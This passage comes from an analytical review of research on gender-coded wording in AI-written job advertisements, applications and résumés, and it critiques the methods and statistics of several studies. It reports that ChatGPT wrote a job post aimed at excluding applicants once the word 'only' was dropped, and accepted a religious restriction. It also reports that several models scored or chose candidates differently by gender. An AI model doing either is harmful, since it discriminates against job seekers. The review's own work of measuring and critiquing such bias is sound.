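| At least 66% men | 364 | 49% | 6% | 46% |

The wording clearly follows the gender mix of the occupation. Damelang and colleagues don't give a correlation, but scoring the table's three rows and three labels as −1, 0 and +1 gives a rough figure of about 0.33, so the gender mix accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the labels. Even among male-dominated occupations, slightly more had mostly feminine-coded descriptions than mostly masculine-coded ones.

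The real link is probably stronger than this, because some of the labels depend on very few words. The researchers found 197,727 coded words, or about one for every five advertisements. An average occupation had around 280, which is plenty, but one with the minimum of 30 advertisements would have had about six, so chance could easily decide its label.

Wording also varied with seniority. Masculine-coded words outnumbered feminine-coded ones in 59% of leadership and supervisory occupations, compared with 30% of the others. The share rose to 73% for leadership jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but in health and social services this was true of only one of the seven leadership jobs. If an audit compares a model's advertisement for a "nurse" with human-written advertisements for head nurses, a difference in rank could therefore be mistaken for a difference between the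 model and people.

Differences in gender coding can be much smaller within a single field than across fields. In the LinkedIn computing advertisements that Dutta scored, masculine-coded postings were more common in every job role, and country, industry and role had very little effect on the score. An audit limited to computing jobs would therefore find almost no differences between roles in the human-written advertisements to compare with the model's. It could detect an overall tilt towards masculine or feminine wording, but its estimate of the slope across occupations would be mostly noise.

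The differences involve few words, even across a wide range of jobs. A model that doubled the 2011 gap in masculine-coded words between male-dominated and female-dominated occupations would widen it by only about 1.4 words per 500-word advertisement. An audit would therefore need many drafts per occupation to measure the change.

### Job descriptions from four fields

*A Corpus-Based Study of Gendered Patterns in English Job-Related Texts* has the data needed to examine whether models amplify, mirror or soften occupational stereotypes. It includes both model-written and real job descriptions from fields such as engineering, education, public administration and healthcare. The descriptions total about 350,000 words, or nearly 600 each, making them much longer than GPT-3's drafts.

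According to its abstract, the study found that models often associate agentic qualities such as leadership and assertiveness with jobs that people see as male-dominated, and communal qualities such as empathy and cooperation with jobs stereotypically linked to women. The abstract describes this as reproducing traditional stereotypes but does not claim that the model exaggerates them. It does not report word counts for either set of texts, the size of the gap between fields, or how strongly the real advertisements showed the same pattern.

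The abstract's description would fit the model whether its gap between engineering and healthcare was half the human one, equal to it or twice as large. The study still makes it less likely that developers' later training has completely removed or reversed the occupational pattern. How much less likely depends on the strength of the pattern, which the abstract doesn't give.

### Scoring ChatGPT's job applications

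*Probing social bias in labor market text generation by ChatGPT* reports far more detail, but on model-written job applications rather than advertisements. In April 2024 the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo more than 33,000 job advertisements from LinkedIn and asked it to write an application for each. They then scored each advertisement and application for gender bias and compared the two.

Their scoring method uses BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. It works like this:

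1. The program hides one word of the text, skipping articles, prepositions and other function words.
2. BERT estimates how probable every word in its vocabulary is as a replacement.
3. The program looks up the probabilities of the words on a masculine list and a feminine list, keeps the most probable ones, and ranks them together, with 1 for the most probable.
4. The score for that blank is the average rank of the feminine words minus the average rank of the masculine words.
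5. The program repeats this for each word and averages the results.

For example, BERT might rank four words for the blank in "We need a ___ engineer" in the order "confident", "attentive", "active", "caring". The feminine words ("attentive" and "caring") then have an average rank of (2 + 4) / 2 = 3, and the masculine words ("confident" and "active") have an average rank of (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. The score is the feminine average minus the masculine average, 3 − 2 = +1, which counts as masculine.

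Unlike a word list, this method takes account of the whole sentence, but the score for a blank doesn't depend on the word that was removed. "We need a caring engineer" and "We need a confident engineer" get the same score for the adjective, and the choice of adjective matters only through its effect on BERT's predictions for the other blanks. The score therefore reflects what BERT predicts for such a text as well as what the writer chose. If BERT predicts words like "confident" for engineers, an advertisement for an engineer can score as masculine without containing any masculine-coded words.

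To check the method, experts in sociology and management, at least some of them from the project team, labelled a sample of advertisements. Their labels had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the method's scores. In a second test, the method was very good at telling biographies of men from those of women. But that test used lists of words such as "he" and "she", so it gives little evidence of how well the method handles words such as "confident" and "caring".

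### Narrower differences, slightly more masculine wording

The researchers used four pairs of word lists. "Psychological cues" covers agentic and communal traits, and is the closest match to what other audits count as gender-coded words. "Role description" contrasts social skills with pressure and speed, and "work–family characteristics" contrasts parental leave and flexible hours with weekend work and long hours. "Social characteristics" covers explicit gender words such as "she" and "man".

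The table gives the average score in each set of texts, the standard deviation (SD), and the correlation between an advertisement's score and that of its application. Positive scores are masculine. The last column is a slope calculated from the published figures:

slope = correlation × (SD of applications / SD of advertisements)

| Dimension | Average, ads | Average, applications | SD, ads | SD, applications | Correlation | Slope |
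|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological cues | −0.030 | 0.039 | 0.703 | 0.533 | 0.644 | 0.49 |
| Role description | 3.188 | 3.020 | 1.550 | 1.060 | 0.708 | 0.48 |
| Work–family | 0.455 | 0.513 | 0.290 | 0.203 | 0.451 | 0.32 |
| Explicit gender words | 0.435 | 0.550 | 0.355 | 0.288 | 0.777 | 0.63 |

On all four dimensions, advertisements with more masculine scores led to applications with more masculine scores, but the differences between the applications were smaller. For psychological cues, two advertisements 2 points apart would lead, on average, to applications about 1 point apart. The standard deviation also fell on every dimension, by 19% to 32%.

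The averages moved towards masculine wording on three dimensions and away from it on role description. For psychological cues the shift was 0.07 points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. This is a small shift, and it is highly statistically significant only because the sample is so large. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 48% of the advertisements and 53% of the applications were on the masculine side of zero.

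The researchers also tested the size of the scores, ignoring direction. It fell by 23% for psychological cues and 6% for role description, and rose by 8% for work–family characteristics and 18% for explicit gender words. This test adds little on the last three dimensions because nearly all the texts had positive scores there, so a larger size just means a more masculine average.

From these results, the researchers conclude that ChatGPT amplifies the biases in job advertisements. They use "amplify" to mean that the average shifts towards masculine language. That shift can matter to job seekers, and the researchers also worry that more uniform language would leave less room for other ways of presenting oneself. But occupational stereotypes are about differences between jobs, and narrowing those differences is the opposite of amplifying them. The researchers themselves write that ChatGPT seems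 to mitigate the advertisements' extreme masculine scores on role description.

### Why these slopes don't settle the question

The slopes of 0.3 to 0.6 compare individual advertisements, not occupations, and most of the variation in human advertisements may have nothing to do with the occupation, so the slopes don't prove that ChatGPT softens stereotypes. A gap of 0.40 standard deviations, as in the first of the 2011 studies, accounts for only about 4% of the variation among advertisements if the two groups of occupations are equal in size. The rest comes from employers, writing styles and chance.

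Suppose half of the LinkedIn advertisements were for nurses, with an average score of −0.14 for psychological cues, and half were for engineers, with an average of +0.14, a gap of 0.4 standard deviations. ChatGPT could double that gap while leaving out many of the quirks of individual employers. The standard deviation of all the applications could still fall to 0.533, with a correlation of 0.644. The published figures are therefore compatible with amplification across occupations, even though they show softening across individual advertisements.

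The example assumes that occupation affects the BERT score as little as it affected the 2011 word counts. It may matter more, because the BERT score depends on context and a nurse's duties are very different from an engineer's. If occupation accounted for most of the variation, the gap could not double without a wider spread in the applications. Average scores for each occupation would resolve this, but the paper doesn't give them.

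The study also has no human-written applications to compare with ChatGPT's, so nobody can separate the effect of the model from the effect of switching from advertisements to applications. Advertisements contain company histories, benefits and legal statements, which differ widely between employers. Applications follow a more standard format, so their scores would probably vary less even if people wrote them. People also praise their own abilities when they apply for a job, which could make the average score more masculine without any bias from ChatGPT.

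An advertisement's score predicts the application's score with a correlation of 0.64, so much of the difference between applications comes from the advertisement. This contradicts the researchers' claim that using real advertisements as standard prompts isolates the model's bias. They argue that any departure from neutrality in the applications must come from the model. Some of the correlation is close to automatic, since an application for a nursing job has to mention nursing, and BERT will predict similar words in both texts.

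Using the same version of BERT for both texts cancels out some of its biases, as the researchers point out, and two other versions gave consistent results, so the finding is unlikely to be a technical fluke. But the human applications and the averages by occupation are still missing.

### Résumés written for women and for men

A study of résumés provides more indirect evidence, with newer data and a stronger experimental design. *Automating inequality?*, by Italian and French researchers, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. They assigned the applicant's gender at random, so differences between women's and men's résumés must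 come from the gender in the prompt or from chance.

The Peruvian newspaper El Comercio lists how often some kinds of wording appeared in résumés for women compared with those for men:

| Kind of wording | Résumés for women |
|---|---|
| Language skills | 31.1% more |
| Meaning of the work | 15.6% more |
| Agreeable personality | 10% more |
| Tasks that don't lead to promotion | 6.5% more |
| Ambitious jobs | 5.1% less |
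| Physical traits | 19.4% less |

The categories closest to communal and agentic wording are agreeable personality and ambitious jobs. In both, the differences between résumés for men and women are fairly small. For every 20 terms for ambitious jobs in the men's résumés, the women's had about 19. Small differences can still add up to a recognizable pattern. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier identified the intended gender of 81% of the résumés, compared with about half by guessing.

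These results show that language models associate coded wording with gender and use that association when the prompt mentions a man or a woman. A request for an advertisement usually mentions neither. The word "carpenter" may make masculine wording more probable, but the experiment doesn't measure how strong that effect is. It may well be weaker than the effect of stating the gender. In another part of the study, the models' pay recommendations differed less between men and women when the only sign of gender was the applicant's name.

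### Two other meanings of "mirror" and "amplify"

The researchers also had the models screen applicants and suggest salaries. The models gave applicants lower scores in occupations where their gender is a minority, with a difference of about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. In occupations with fewer than 10% women, a female applicant's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. Commenting on the results in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) ("the use of AI in hiring reproduces inequalities"), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School calls AI a mirror of the labor market.

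The average difference in scores across all occupations was close to zero because the disadvantages for women and for men canceled out. Carrasco Farré concludes that auditors should check each occupation separately, which is good advice for audits of advertisements too.

"Mirror" here describes only the direction of the bias, so the screening results don't establish a slope of 1. The pay recommendations come closer to measuring its size. They averaged 1.6% less for women, which Carrasco Farré describes as far below the real pay gap. But this isn't good evidence of softening, because the real gap includes differences in experience and working hours, while the experiment compared applicants who differed only in gender.

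The study also uses "algorithmic amplification" in its own sense, to warn that one model may add gendered wording to a résumé and another may then treat the applicant differently when screening it. Two modest biases could add up to a larger one, even if neither model exaggerates what people do. The researchers also found that asking for gender neutrality left much of the bias in place. According to Carrasco Farré, asking the models to favor women overcorrected, changing the scores by more than 20%.

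If a model writes a job advertisement with masculine-coded wording and an applicant gives it to ChatGPT for help writing an application, the application will probably repeat some of that wording, judging by the correlations above. Nobody has followed a single vacancy from advertisement to application to screening, so the combined effect is unknown.

### What each study can support

| Study | What it compares | Amplify, mirror or soften? |
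|---|---|---|
| *A Corpus-Based Study of Gendered Patterns in English Job-Related Texts* | Model-written and real job descriptions | Any of the three, since its abstract gives no sizes |
| *Probing social bias in labor market text generation by ChatGPT* | Real advertisements and ChatGPT's applications | Softening between individual texts, but any of the three between occupations |
| *Automating inequality?*, résumé wording | Models' résumés for women and for men | None, because it doesn't compare the models with human writers |
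| *Automating inequality?*, screening | Models' scores for women and men in each occupation | Mirroring of the direction of segregation, but not of its size |

There is therefore no proof that language models amplify or soften the gendered wording of job advertisements. It is reasonable to assume for now that they mirror it, because they learned from human advertisements, but none of these studies measured a slope of 1 across occupations.

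## How do the prompt and the model version change the result?

Rewording the prompt or switching models probably affects gender-coded wording, but there is little evidence on job advertisements. Much of it comes from Textio and Develop Diverse, which score drafts with the products they sell. No published study seems to have counted the gender-coded words in advertisements that several models wrote from the same prompts.

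### From generic to specific requests

In 2023 Textio compared ChatGPT's responses to three kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Example | Bias that Textio measured |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | "Write a job post for a frontend engineer" | Mostly gender-neutral or close to it, with some racial bias in certain roles and significant age bias in tech roles |
| Detailed | "Write a job post for a software engineer at a healthcare organization in Chicago" | Higher, especially for race and age |
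| Specifying identity | The same kind of request, but for a "white woman frontend engineer" | Highest |

The size of the test is unclear. The article gives 167 job posts in its subtitle, hundreds of generic prompts in its text, and thousands of posts in its headline. Textio scored the drafts with its own undisclosed formula. Textio's *I wrote thousands of documents with ChatGPT*, which introduces the series, says in summary that the most compelling text was also the most biased. This conclusion suits Textio, which sells bias-checking software, because it means that recruiters who get a usable draft from ChatGPT still need the software.

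The company's explanation for the rise has little to do with gender-coded words. The company gives the example of a request for an HR manager who is "passionate about learning and development". It says people who work in that field are mostly white, so the requirement changes who applies. That may be true, but the same would apply to an advertisement written by a person, and the phrase isn't gender-coded according to the 2011 list.

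The same request does contain a masculine-coded word, "analytics". If the draft repeated it, a word count would attribute it to ChatGPT. An auditor could avoid this by excluding words already in the prompt, or by giving human writers the same requirements. Textio doesn't report doing either, so its test can't show whether detailed requests make ChatGPT itself more biased.

Requests that specify identity mostly test whether ChatGPT will refuse to state a preference openly, which is a more obvious problem than coded wording. In Textio's tests, it declined to write a software engineering post "that only white people will apply to", but complied when the prompt left out "only". It accepted every restriction that wasn't about race or gender, including a request for a devout Christian.

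### Asking for an unbiased draft

Asking GPT-3 for an unbiased advertisement barely changed its average score, and GPT-4's advertisements scored worse than human ones even when Develop Diverse asked for inclusive wording. But the GPT-4 test included no advertisements written from a neutral prompt, so the request may have helped without closing the gap. To measure its effect, an auditor has to give the same model the same jobs with and without the instruction. Borchers and colleagues did this with GPT-3 in 2022, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of job advertisements with a newer model.

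Such instructions have had modest results on other tasks. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) had models invent sets of 20 user profiles, then added an instruction to represent diversity in gender, age, ethnicity and other characteristics. The instruction produced no statistically significant improvement in any kind of bias. The paper concludes that it doesn't reduce bias, which goes slightly too far, since a test can miss a small improvement.

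*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) measured how much higher models rated job candidates' confident answers than hedged ones. Telling the models to avoid bias reduced the gap by about 10.5% on average, though it made little difference to several mid-sized models. A method that changed how the models represented the two styles internally reduced the gap by 55.8%, though from a somewhat different baseline. Similarly, fine-tuning changed GPT-3's advertisements far more than diversity prompts did. However, recruiters who use ChatGPT through its website can change only the prompt.

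The wording of an instruction can also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, cites earlier work in which minimal changes to a prompt often shifted the pattern of bias or reversed its direction. A test of one instruction, such as "use unbiased language", is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

### Giving the model words to avoid

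A recruiter could also give the model a list of masculine-coded words to avoid. This is more precise than asking for "unbiased" wording, and newer models would probably comply fairly well. No published experiment seems to have examined how well they do so in job advertisements, or what they write instead.

The closest example used a word list to produce gender-coded language deliberately. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, needed 40 advertisements that were clearly agentic or clearly communal. They prompted Google's Gemini 3 Flash with keywords for the intended theme. Kitahara then checked each draft against the 2011 lists, to confirm that it contained the intended words and none from the other list, and edited it by hand. In describing this process, they don't report how many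 drafts needed changes, so we can't tell how reliably the model followed the keywords.

The researchers then had six small models that anyone can download rate how well each advertised job suited equally qualified male and female candidates. Agentic advertisements led to lower ratings for women, and communal ones partly reversed the penalty. The effect size for agentic advertisements was a rank-biserial correlation of 0.309, which means that a random rating from the favored group would be higher than one from the other group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

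Coded wording in a draft could therefore matter even if human readers barely react to it, because an employer may later use a model to match candidates with the job. But the job titles in this comparison also changed with the theme, from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so the wording of the descriptions may not explain the whole effect.

A test of a prompt that forbids a list of words could have the same weakness as the fine-tuning test of GPT-3. If the auditor scores the drafts with the same list, the result shows only whether the model avoided the listed words. The model might replace "ambitious", which is on the 2011 list, with "driven", which isn't. The masculine count would fall by one, although most readers would see little difference. Gender Decoder's longer list includes both words, so its count wouldn't change.

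### Revising a finished draft

Many employers already have an advertisement and want a model to improve it. Develop Diverse says it has analyzed hundreds of advertisements, including originals and versions rewritten by language models, but it gives scores for only one, an advertisement for a recruiter. The original scored 36 for inclusivity. After the company asked a model to make the text inclusive towards everyone, the score rose to 45, well below the 90 that the company considers inclusive.

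The company reports that other rewrites also brought marginal improvements at best, and that some advertisements scored worse afterwards. It doesn't name the model or give an average. It also warns that results varied between runs, so a higher score, including the one in its own example, could be a real improvement or chance.

In the article's rewrites, the model added phrases such as "We'd love to hear from you" and "Feel free to reach out", along with emojis and new paragraphs about company culture. Develop Diverse says that new drafts have a similar problem, because a request for inclusive writing often produces a very warm text that may discourage men and neurodivergent people. It provides no data, but the claim is easy to test.

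If the company is right, a common scoring rule could make a revision look better than it is. Suppose an advertisement has six masculine-coded words and three feminine-coded ones, a difference of +3. The model keeps all six masculine-coded words and adds three feminine-coded ones, "supportive", "together" and the "feel" in "feel free to contact us". The difference is now zero, so the advertisement counts as balanced. Counting the two groups separately would show that the model removed none of the masculine-coded words.

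In the study that Cultural Infusion summarized, ChatGPT's neutral versions did better, perhaps because "use neutral language" is a narrower request than "be inclusive towards everyone".

*Reducing Gender Bias in LinkedIn Job Ads* (2025), a thesis from the Belgian university UCLouvain, used a more specialized tool, an autoencoder, which converts a text into a compact set of numbers and then reconstructs the text from them. The reconstruction was meant to remove gender bias while preserving the meaning. In a simulation of LinkedIn's recommendation system, the rewritten advertisements still reached relevant candidates, with a more even balance of men and women. But some new phrases sounded unnatural or made no sense. The simulation also can't show whether real people would apply, and a recruiter using ChatGPT would get a very different kind of rewrite.

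### One test of three models

Only one published test, a small 2024 comparison by Develop Diverse, seems to have used the same procedure on several models writing job advertisements. The company explained inclusive advertisements to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then asked each model to write one advertisement for each of ten jobs. It published only the overall inclusivity score, which also covers age, disability and other characteristics, so the results don't show which model used the most masculine-coded wording.

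| Job | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance reporting manager | 46 | 35 | 67 |
| Store manager | 28 | 19 | 36 |
| Senior software engineer | 54 | 27 | 61 |
| Deck electrician | 60 | 47 | 49 |
| Senior editor | 35 | 25 | 58 |
| Junior product designer | 53 | 25 | 62 |
| Medical assistant | 60 | 26 | 62 |
| Maintenance mechanic | 38 | 38 | 53 |
| History teacher | 38 | 31 | 39 |
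| Regional security officer | 49 | 49 | 62 |
| **Average** | **46.1** | **32.2** | **54.9** |

Claude scored higher than Gemini for all ten jobs and higher than GPT-4o for nine. The company counts only eight wins for Claude, treating the security officer as an exception, but this contradicts its own scores. In a job-by-job comparison, Claude led Gemini by an average of 22.7 points (95% confidence interval roughly 13 to 32) and GPT-4o by 8.8 points (roughly 2 to 16). The ranking is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but the test used only one draft per job, and newer models have since replaced all three.

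The job mattered about as much as the model. Averaged over the three models, the store manager's advertisement scored 28 and the security officer's 53, a gap of about 26 points. The gap between the best and worst models was 23 points. An audit that gives one model mostly retail jobs and another mostly security jobs could reverse the models' ranking.

This also means the figures don't show that GPT-4o was better than the older GPT-4, which averaged 40.9 in the company's larger study. GPT-4o's average is about 5 points higher, but an average of ten scores this varied has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the ten jobs weren't a random sample.

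### Why the separate studies don't form a trend

Arranging the earlier audits by model may not reliably show progress. The table lists those that compared a model with human writers.

| Study | Model | Request | Measure | Model compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borchers and colleagues | GPT-3 | Neutral prompt | Average of four word counts, including upbeat words | 18% higher |
| Develop Diverse, 2023 | ChatGPT | Based on the job title | Inclusivity score for women | 27 points lower |
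| Develop Diverse, 2024 | GPT-4 | Inclusive wording | Inclusivity score for women | 13 points lower |
| The student poster from Vienna | GPT-4 | Recruiter role | Share of ads labelled masculine | 78.5% against 15.1% |

Two comparisons between studies cannot isolate the effect of the model version, because the request, the jobs and the human advertisements changed along with the model. Masculine wording appears much more common in the GPT-4 results on the student poster than in the GPT-3 results, but those two studies also used different measures. Bias appears to have halved between Develop Diverse's two studies.

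The last two rows are both for GPT-4, yet one shows a moderate gap and the other a very large one. When results for one model differ this much between studies, we can't attribute a difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to the models.

"ChatGPT" is a product, and OpenAI has changed the model behind it many times. Auditors could have tested ChatGPT in February 2023 and again in 2026 without testing any of the same models. To compare releases, an auditor would need to record the exact version and run the same prompts on each one.

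Some suitable advertisements may already exist. For *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) used 13 models to write 700 job descriptions, ten for each of 70 occupations. He used them only to test candidate selection and didn't score their wording, but he published them all. If the models contributed equally, each wrote about 54. That might be enough to detect a large difference in overall tilt between models, if the files record which model wrote each description. But there is on average less than one description per model for each occupation, which is too few to estimate a reliable slope. Rozado also varied the prompt and chose the temperature at random, which makes the descriptions more diverse but adds noise to a comparison between models.

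### Evidence from related tasks

Researchers have compared models much more thoroughly on other tasks, such as choosing pronouns and selecting candidates, which measure the gender a model associates with a job or prefers in an applicant. The results show how easily the direction of a bias can change, but they don't establish whether a model's advertisements lean masculine or feminine. An advertisement usually mentions no particular person, and a model that prefers women as candidates could still fill its advertisements with masculine-coded words such as "competitive" and "lead".

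Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 45 occupations. They used 20 sentences, such as one about a cashier who receives compliments for "his" or "her" friendly demeanor, and ran each combination five times. The models had to do one of three things:

- fill in a missing pronoun
- choose the likelier of two complete sentences, one with a male pronoun and one with a female pronoun
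- continue a sentence that stopped just before the pronoun.

In a separate test, the models generated first names for people in each occupation. The researchers then fitted a straight line relating the share of female pronouns or names a model produced for each occupation to the share of women in that occupation in the United States. A slope of 1 means that the model's share rises as fast as the real one. The table gives the slope, followed in brackets by the female share that the line predicts for an occupation with equal numbers of men and women.

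| Model | Missing pronoun | Choice of sentence | Continuation | First names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 (20%) | 0.43 (77%) | 0.79 (25%) | 0.42 (46%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 (38%) | 0.33 (85%) | 0.75 (40%) | 0.35 (37%) |
| PaLM 2 | 0.99 (40%) | 0.49 (76%) | 0.90 (43%) | 0.59 (43%) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.79 (29%) | 0.33 (70%) | 0.69 (35%) | 0.52 (46%) |

For an occupation split evenly between women and men, GPT-4o would use a female pronoun 38% of the time when filling in a blank but choose the female sentence 85% of the time. The other three models also switched from mostly male to mostly female between these tasks. The type of task changed the slope more than the model did. The gap between the highest and lowest slopes was 0.17 to 0.25 across models on the same task, and 0.37 to 0.63 across tasks for the same model.

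Döll and colleagues conclude that the prompting method mattered more than the choice of model. This suggests that auditors of job advertisements should vary the prompt before attributing a result to the model. But changing the type of task alters a prompt much more than rewording a request for an advertisement does, so the effect may not be the same size for advertisements. All 16 slopes are below 1, but this doesn't show that models soften stereotypes in advertisements. The slopes compare pronouns and names with employment statistics, while an audit of advertisements has to compare the model's wording with human wording.

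Rozado's own experiment found bias in a more consistent direction. Each of 22 models read a job description and two résumés, one with a male name and one with a female name, and picked the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and repeated the test, so a model that ignored gender would have chosen women half the time. Overall, the models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases, and every model favored women by a statistically significant margin. The bias had no clear link with the size of the model or with the extra computation that "reasoning" models do before answering.

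The preference almost disappeared when the models rated one résumé at a time on a scale from 1 to 10. Women's ratings averaged only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's, and the difference wasn't significant for any single model. A slight preference can decide the choice between closely matched candidates while barely changing their average ratings.

Results varied much more with other models and prompts. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements from India and had several mid-sized models choose between equally qualified men and women. Mistral AI's Ministral chose the woman in 1.4% of cases, while Google's Gemma chose her in 87.3%. In *JobFair* (2024), seven of ten models gave men significantly lower scores in at least one industry. Auditors therefore can't assume that two models will be biased in the same direction, even on the same task.

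*Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026), a Turin study of GPT-5, comes closer to the wording of advertisements. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues created 24 fictional Italian graduates, half of them women, with the same range of experience for both genders. They asked GPT-5 three times per person for a suitable job, an industry and three adjectives describing the candidate. The adjectives differed significantly between men and women (p = 0.002), but the job titles (p = 0.27) and industries (p = 0.38) did not. GPT-5 used relational and emotional adjectives such as "empathetic" 27 times for women and 11 times for men, and leadership adjectives such as "ambitious" 13 times for women and 25 times for men.

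An audit of the job titles alone would have missed the difference in adjectives. Still, 36 suggestions per gender are too few to rule out a moderate difference in titles, and five of the six human resources jobs went to women. The p-value for the adjectives is probably too low, because the test treats 216 adjectives from 24 profiles as independent. The gaps are large enough that the association is probably real, but the prompt stated each candidate's gender, as in the résumé study.

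The team then removed gender from the prompt. In *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment* (2026), they gave GPT-5 114 real LinkedIn advertisements and asked it to describe the ideal candidate for each, including whether that person was male or female. It made 81 of the candidates male and 33 female. All the candidates for human resources jobs were women, and all those for operations, technical and manufacturing jobs were men. The prompt offered no neutral option, so GPT-5 had to choose a gender even if it leaned only slightly towards one. The experiment shows that GPT-5 can infer a stereotyped gender from an advertisement that someone else wrote. The team didn't test whether it would put the same stereotypes into its own advertisements.
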